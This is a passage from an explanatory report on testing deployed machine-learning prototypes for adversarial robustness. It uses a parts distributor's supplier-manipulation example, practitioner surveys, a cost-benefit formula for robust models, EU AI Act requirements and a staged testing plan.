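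The engineer cannot observe p directly and has to estimate it. If 900 of 1,000 copies fall in the same class, a cautious estimate of p, at 95% confidence, is about 0.88, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.60. Because p is estimated, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. A coding error could also invalidate a proof. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

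The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original, so the distributor would have to run the classifier on many noisy copies of the input for each decision. The guarantee shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that never places an expedited order would have a very large certified radius because it gives the same answer on every noisy copy. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs apply only to the cases tested, not to next month's cases.

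### Why the distance measure suits tables poorly

A radius of 0.64 standard deviations is 1.28 days of lead time. It covers a supplier who adds one day to a quote but not one who adds two. Covering all three days the supplier could add requires a radius of more than 1.5. With σ = 0.5, more than 99.8% of the noisy copies must agree to reach that radius. A larger σ makes large radii easier to reach, but it also hides real differences between records and lowers clean accuracy.

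The radius also covers changes that the supplier cannot make. In a case with log-odds of −1.0, three extra days add 0.75, so the supplier cannot trigger an order. But if the forecast moves too, the boundary is only 1.06 away, so no correct method can certify a radius of 1.5 even though the case is safe from the supplier.

The distance measure suits categories even less well. Changing a record from one category to another moves a 1 between two columns, which is a distance of 1.41. A radius of 0.64 therefore excludes every change of category, even when an applicant could easily tick a different box. Yet it includes invalid records with fractions in the category columns.

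Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails under a distance limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic threat model too. This is less certain for tabular data, where fixed fields and rules for valid records may exclude the changes the attack used.

In a time series, small changes on many days add up to a large distance. Suppose the distributor smooths its whole pipeline, from 128 days of orders to the final decision, and measures each daily total in standard deviations of 20 units. A false order of 15 units on one day moves the input by a distance of 0.75, which is outside the certified radius of 0.64. If the customer spreads the false orders evenly over all 128 days, the certificate covers only about 1.1 units a day.

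## Why prototypes defer the test and what a first test would take

Some developers leave adversarial testing of their prototypes to future work, so they never reach these questions. No one has measured how often this happens, but a few recent papers provide examples.

*Intelligent DDoS Attack Detection in Software-Defined Networks Using Explainable Machine Learning* describes a classifier that detects floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a network. The study used one dataset, split once into training and test records. It states that the model "was not evaluated for adversarial robustness, concept drift, or real-time computational cost", and lists adversarial defences as future work. *An Adaptive Framework for Intrusion Detection in IoT Security Using MAML*, which classifies traffic from internet-connected devices, also ran offline and lists adversarial robustness as a future direction, and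 neither paper explains why it deferred the test.

*SiBot*, a system that attributes AI-generated text to its source, is already in production. Its developers had not tested it against deliberate paraphrasing, although they note that recent research identifies this as the main way such detectors fail.

*From Prediction to Action* (2026) describes a pipeline much like the distributor's. 84 models each estimate the probabilities of buy, hold and sell for a currency pair. A final model combines the estimates, and fixed rules turn its output into a trade recommendation, which the system emails every trading day. The paper's limitations section covers the small number of assets, the lack of explanations, extreme market events and data quality, but does not mention deliberate manipulation.

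The word "robustness" can also obscure the lack of adversarial testing. *Hybrid machine learning forecasting for resilient and sustainable pharmaceutical supply chains* calls "robustness studies" the most important area for future research, but it uses the term for ordinary testing, which involves retraining the forecaster repeatedly and testing it on later periods for every product.

Papers about attacks also leave work for later. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* tested mainly one kind of neural network and postponed gradient-boosted trees and complex business rules. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) leaves adversarial training to meteorologists because, with models this large, it would probably cost too much or make the forecasts worse. *Operationalizing Cyber Attack Prediction* (2026) ranks research gaps by priority and gives adversarial robustness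 a lower priority because of its high cost and long timescale, but still recommends mandatory testing for critical systems, such as those that monitor payments.

### Why developers wait

Since the papers say so little about their reasons, most of the evidence comes from surveys of practitioners.

A prototype that reads an archived file has no supplier or order portal, so its developers can't yet list who will write each input. Both network-traffic classifiers were at this stage. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about protective measures such as documentation, fail-safe plans and procedures for handling incidents. The number of measures depended on how far an organisation had got with putting models into production, while company size made no significant difference.

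Many teams also can't name anyone who would attack them. To mislead the currency pipeline, an attacker would have to move the market or corrupt the price feed, and it is hard to say who would do that to change one emailed recommendation. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave several reasons why evasion was irrelevant to them, including that outsiders could not reach the data (11 answers), that the attack did not fit their use of the model (10), and that nobody would be motivated to try (7).

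About 17% of respondents reported that someone had circumvented one of their systems, but only five people (3.6%) described an attack on the machine learning itself. Two of the five described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that they were deliberate. In another case, a partner firm's employees, who felt threatened by automation, stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. A search for gradient attacks would not have found this. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through an online group for users of an adversarial-testing library, so their respondents may have been more alert to attacks than most practitioners.

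A lack of skills is another obstacle. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, more worried about phishing and malware, said that it "looks futuristic". Most of the 28 worked in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, and none was a start-up, so other firms were probably even less prepared. In the 2022 survey, 82% of respondents said they knew machine learning, but only 29% said they knew about attacks on it.

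A newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), found that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning had no significant link to concern. The survey had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a 2023 conference, so it can't show how common such concern is today.

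Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer about their tools, 22 lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28.) General attack libraries already existed in 2020, but they do not include the rules of a particular table or pipeline. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) used the two largest Python libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox, on a deployed classifier. The researchers had to rebuild each altered input and run it through the real pipeline, because a naive model of the permitted changes made the classifier look substantially less robust than it was.

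Library attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is. ZOO, for example, is a query attack that relies on estimating slopes, and a tree ensemble has no useful slopes. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested whether a bigger budget would help ZOO against XGBoost on phishing data. The robustness score stayed the same when the steps were raised from 20 to 200 and slopes were estimated for every input instead of 12% of them. A newcomer who chose ZOO from the library could easily report that the model was safe.

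Finally, nobody may be asking for the test. The network and text papers include only a sentence or two about adversarial robustness, which suggests that their reviewers did not insist on more. Clients may assume that somebody else has done the work. Many of the security analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected popular machine-learning libraries to resist attacks already, and some organisations relied on their cloud provider for robust algorithms.

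Whether these are good reasons depends on the system. Waiting is reasonable while nobody acts on the output, or when no outsider can write to the inputs. A pharmacy forecaster may have no plausible attacker, but there is an attacker behind every case a network attack detector is meant to catch. Missing skills and tools justify a smaller first test. The case for waiting is weakest for *SiBot*, because people already use it and its developers know how such systems usually fail.

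### Whether a firm needs a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that most firms don't need a robust model, even after deployment. They rate nine combinations of attack and attacker for an average company. The words in brackets in the table are their estimates of p, the share of all predictions that are attacks.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (near zero) | Unrealistic (near zero) | Impractical (near zero) |
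| Extracting data or copying the model | Solvable (low) | Solvable (low) | Impractical (near zero) |
| Evasion | Realistic (low) | Realistic (medium) | Impractical (near zero) |

"Solvable" means a firm can use another remedy, such as adding carefully measured noise to the model's outputs to protect private data. The only remaining reason to build a robust model is evasion by attackers with little or partial knowledge. The researchers based the ratings on their judgement and a reading of the literature, not on measured attack rates.

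They also examined eight reported attacks and asked what would have prevented each one. In the most expensive, thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese tax office, then collected $77 million with false invoices. Fingerprints or in-person registration would have made this much harder. A robust model was one of the few workable remedies in the case of Cylance, an antivirus product. Anyone with a copy could work out which text it treated as a sign of a harmless file and add that text to malware.

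As exceptions to the general advice, Raff and colleagues recommend robustness work for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other targets that offer attackers a high reward, and for firms whose models go into customers' products. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* gives an example of a valuable target, Gmail's malware classifier. The classifier depended partly on a single neural network that identifies file types, and attacks developed on other models could fool that network. Fairly simple defences made it 75% more robust. Attackers would put far less effort into an ordinary distributor, but a supplier trying to fool the distributor's models would not need much effort.

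### How much accuracy to give up

A robust model usually makes more ordinary mistakes, so Raff and colleagues compare that loss with the cost of attacks. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The two models cost the same when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

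On the left, the ordinary model makes its usual errors and fails on every attack. On the right, the robust model has a slightly higher error rate, which is the same with or without an attack. Subtracting the ordinary model's usual errors from both sides leaves

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

and so the largest accuracy loss worth accepting is

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

(Equation 2, the paper's next step, seems to be missing a z after cₙ.) The table gives this loss in percentage points for a model with 95% accuracy.

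| Share of predictions that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 33 | 80 |

At equal costs and a 1% attack rate, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to break even. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, that threshold falls to about 47%, a sign that the firm should look for a human check or a spending limit as well as a better model.

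The distributor is close to the equal-cost case. An unnecessary expedited order wastes £300, and a missed one also costs £300 overall, because the distributor suffers a £600 stock-out but saves the £300 charge. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate, the supplier's false quotes affect 1% of decisions, and a robust version loses half a percentage point of accuracy. The robust version then saves £300 × (0.0095 − 0.005), or £1.35 per decision. With 1,000 decisions a year, that is £1,350, which a few days of an analyst's time would use up.

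Raff and colleagues say that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, while *Operationalizing Cyber Attack Prediction* gives three to ten times. The lower range is more plausible for a small tabular model. Ten PGD steps add ten gradient calculations to each ordinary one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

For TabTransformer, the credit-scoring network in *TabularBench*, adversarial training cut accuracy over all loans from 63.3% to 59.0%. If a fraudulent loan costs the lender as much as an ordinary default, this loss is worthwhile under the formula only when attacks make up at least about 7% of applications. A lender might accept the loss at a lower attack rate if a fraudulent loan costs far more.

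The paper concludes that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but this does not follow from its equation, in which z rises with A. When the ordinary model is more accurate, its robust version gets more of the attacked cases right, so the firm can give up more accuracy in exchange for robustness.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation prices building a robust model. Testing the existing model is much cheaper, and the result can show whether building a robust one makes sense. The equation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If a test shows that only a share s of them cause an error, the acceptable loss becomes

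z = cₐp(s − (1 − A)) / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

With equal costs, a 1% attack rate and s = 0.5, the loss worth accepting falls from 0.95 points to 0.45. It falls to zero if the error rate is no higher on attacked cases than on others. This would apply to the botnet detector that kept its full 95.3% accuracy under attack, provided the search was strong enough.

The distributor can also measure p. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, which put an upper limit on how common attacks could be. If the analysts compare 300 randomly chosen quotes with the carrier's records and find no false ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all quotes are false. They need records that the supplier can't influence by delivering late on purpose.

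Some of the table's low attack rates depend on break-ins being difficult. The near-zero rate for white-box attacks assumes that stealing a model takes more effort than the attack is worth. The paper was published in 2025, and if AI tools have since made break-ins easier, the attack rate p could be higher than the table allows. If an attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, raising p from 0.1% to 1% still leaves the acceptable accuracy loss under one point. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, the same rise increases the acceptable loss from under nine points to 48.

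More break-ins do not always strengthen the case for a robust model, though. An intruder who can open the distributor's database can change the lead time to 30 days or place an order directly, and a robust classifier stops neither. It helps mainly when someone steals the model and the attack then comes from outside, for example from a supplier who bought the weights. AI tools could also help outsiders build substitute models and plan attacks without breaking in. The paper already rates that kind of evasion as realistic, so its figure in the table is the one most likely to need raising. Raff and colleagues expect the balance to shift over time and advise firms to include robustness in their long-term plans.

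### What EU law requires

For some systems, the law limits how long developers can defer this work. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and pretrained components, adversarial examples, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also deal with feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

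The article sets no ε, attack method or pass mark. A provider could argue that a particular measure was not appropriate, but would struggle to show that a defence works without having attacked it.

Systems that score individuals' creditworthiness or screen job applicants generally count as high-risk, but software that orders spare parts normally does not. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A credit-scoring prototype started now could easily still be in use in December 2027.

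### A first test, cheapest steps first

A prototype does not need the full programme of attacks. The table lists the steps in order of how long they take. The times are rough estimates that assume one analyst who knows the code and a pipeline about the size of the distributor's.

| Step | Tools | Computing | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List who writes each input, what they could gain and how far they could change it | Data-flow diagram and spreadsheet | None | Half a day to a day |
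| 2. Move each outsider's inputs to their limits on past cases and count the changed decisions | The pipeline itself | Seconds to minutes on a laptop | One day |
| 3. Try every permitted combination, or a large random sample | A short script | Minutes to hours | One day |
| 4. Run attack software if there are too many combinations | ART, Foolbox or Constrained Adaptive Attack | Hours, or longer for large networks | One to two weeks |
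| 5. Plant false training rows and refit | The existing training code | Seconds to days | Two to five days |

The first three steps take about three days and make a reasonable first test. Step 1 requires talking to a buyer and to whoever runs the portals, because the code does not show that a supplier quotes in whole days or that customers can cancel. If no outsider can write to any input, directly or through a feed, the team can stop after Step 1 and record why.

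The team should set a pass mark before running the test, as in the Confiance.ai procedure that Awadid and Robert describe. In that procedure, if the model narrowly fails, the engineer reduces the disturbance until it passes. The distributor's analysts could do the same with false quotes of three, two and then one extra day, and report the longest at which the model still passes.

Most of the work in step 2 is getting the prototype to go from raw inputs to final decision in a single run. Many prototypes are separate notebooks, and somebody copies the forecast from one to the next. Once the pipeline runs as a single function, testing it with three days added to every quoted lead time takes one more pass through the data. This test may already reveal the main weakness, since outsiders tend to know which way to shift the inputs in their favor.

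The supplier and the customer together have 16,384 possible changes. Trying them all on 300 past cases takes about 4.9 million runs. A weighted sum can finish these in seconds, while a model that takes one millisecond per record needs about 82 minutes. The search should include order caps and other safeguards.

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) finds that credit-risk models became more vulnerable during economic stress, and recommends testing those periods separately. A distributor could do the same with past shortages, when more of its cases may have been near the threshold. A yearly average would not show this.

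Step 4 requires more skill because the attacks must follow the rules for valid records. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud detectors, compares such attacks with ones that ignore the rules or remove invalid records afterwards. It also objects to relying on overall accuracy, which can hide a failure like TabNet's on loan defaults when fraud is rare.

For tree ensembles, the team should choose an attack that doesn't need gradients, such as HopSkipJump or Square Attack, which searches at random. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* also used examples from Square Attack as extra training data. This raised XGBoost's robustness score on phishing data by 0.383, the largest gain the paper reports, so the team can train on the adversarial examples it finds in step 4 as a first defence. For forecasters, the team can also scale the whole input window up or down, as Anand and Pappas did, which adds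 little work to PGD. A failed attack on any model is weak evidence of robustness until the team has run the checks for a weak search.

A team can leave step 5 until it plans to refit on live data. The supplier and the customer cannot poison a forecaster trained once on old, checked records. If the distributor schedules automatic refits, step 5 becomes more urgent than step 4.

### Findings that should stop deployment

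An attack that changes a decision is not by itself enough reason to hold back a system. Suppose 8% of the distributor's 1,000 yearly decisions have stock-out probabilities spread evenly between 0.32 and 0.50 and would normally not lead to an expedited order. A supplier who adds three days to every quote earns another £24,000 from 80 extra expedited orders. The distributor pays that sum but avoids about £19,700 of expected stock-out costs, so its net loss is only about £4,300.

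The supplier's £24,000 gain is a strong reason to cheat, so the distributor should delay deployment until somebody compares quotes with arrival dates, even though the net loss might look tolerable. That check costs much less than a robust model and, at the detection rate and penalty assumed earlier, makes the supplier lose money on average with each false quote.

In general, a team should hold back deployment if an outsider could realistically discover, carry out and profit from an attack, the attack would harm the owner more than the owner would accept, and no check outside the model is likely to stop it.

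Some faults should stop deployment whatever the estimated cost. One is having no limit on how much a single supplier or customer can make the system spend. Another is a crash that leads to a harmful default, such as skipping an order without telling anyone. A system that refits itself on data entered by outsiders also shouldn't be deployed until the team can restore an earlier version of the model and data.

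New attacks regularly defeat models that passed tests against older ones. Talluri therefore ranks the belief that a fixed set of attacks can show that a model is safe as the riskiest assumption in the robustness papers he reviewed. The team should record the date, the model version and the attacks it tried, and test again when the model or the list of people who can write to its inputs changes.

### What to write under future work

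A team can help the next one by writing a paragraph that covers which outsiders will write the inputs, what the team has already tried, what remains untested and what event will make the test necessary. A sentence that only promises to "investigate adversarial robustness" gives the next team almost no information. Even a team with time only for step 1 can supply most of these details.

After the first two steps, the distributor's analysts could write:

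In live use, the supplier will enter the lead time and customers' orders will set the daily totals. We tested one attack, in which the supplier overstates every lead time by three days. It triggered extra expedited orders in 8% of 1,000 past cases, at an estimated net cost of £4,300 a year. We have not tested false customer orders, the two attacks together, or the effect of false entries on retraining. A buyer currently approves every expedited order after checking the lead time with the carrier. We will complete those three tests before removing that approval or retraining the models on live data.
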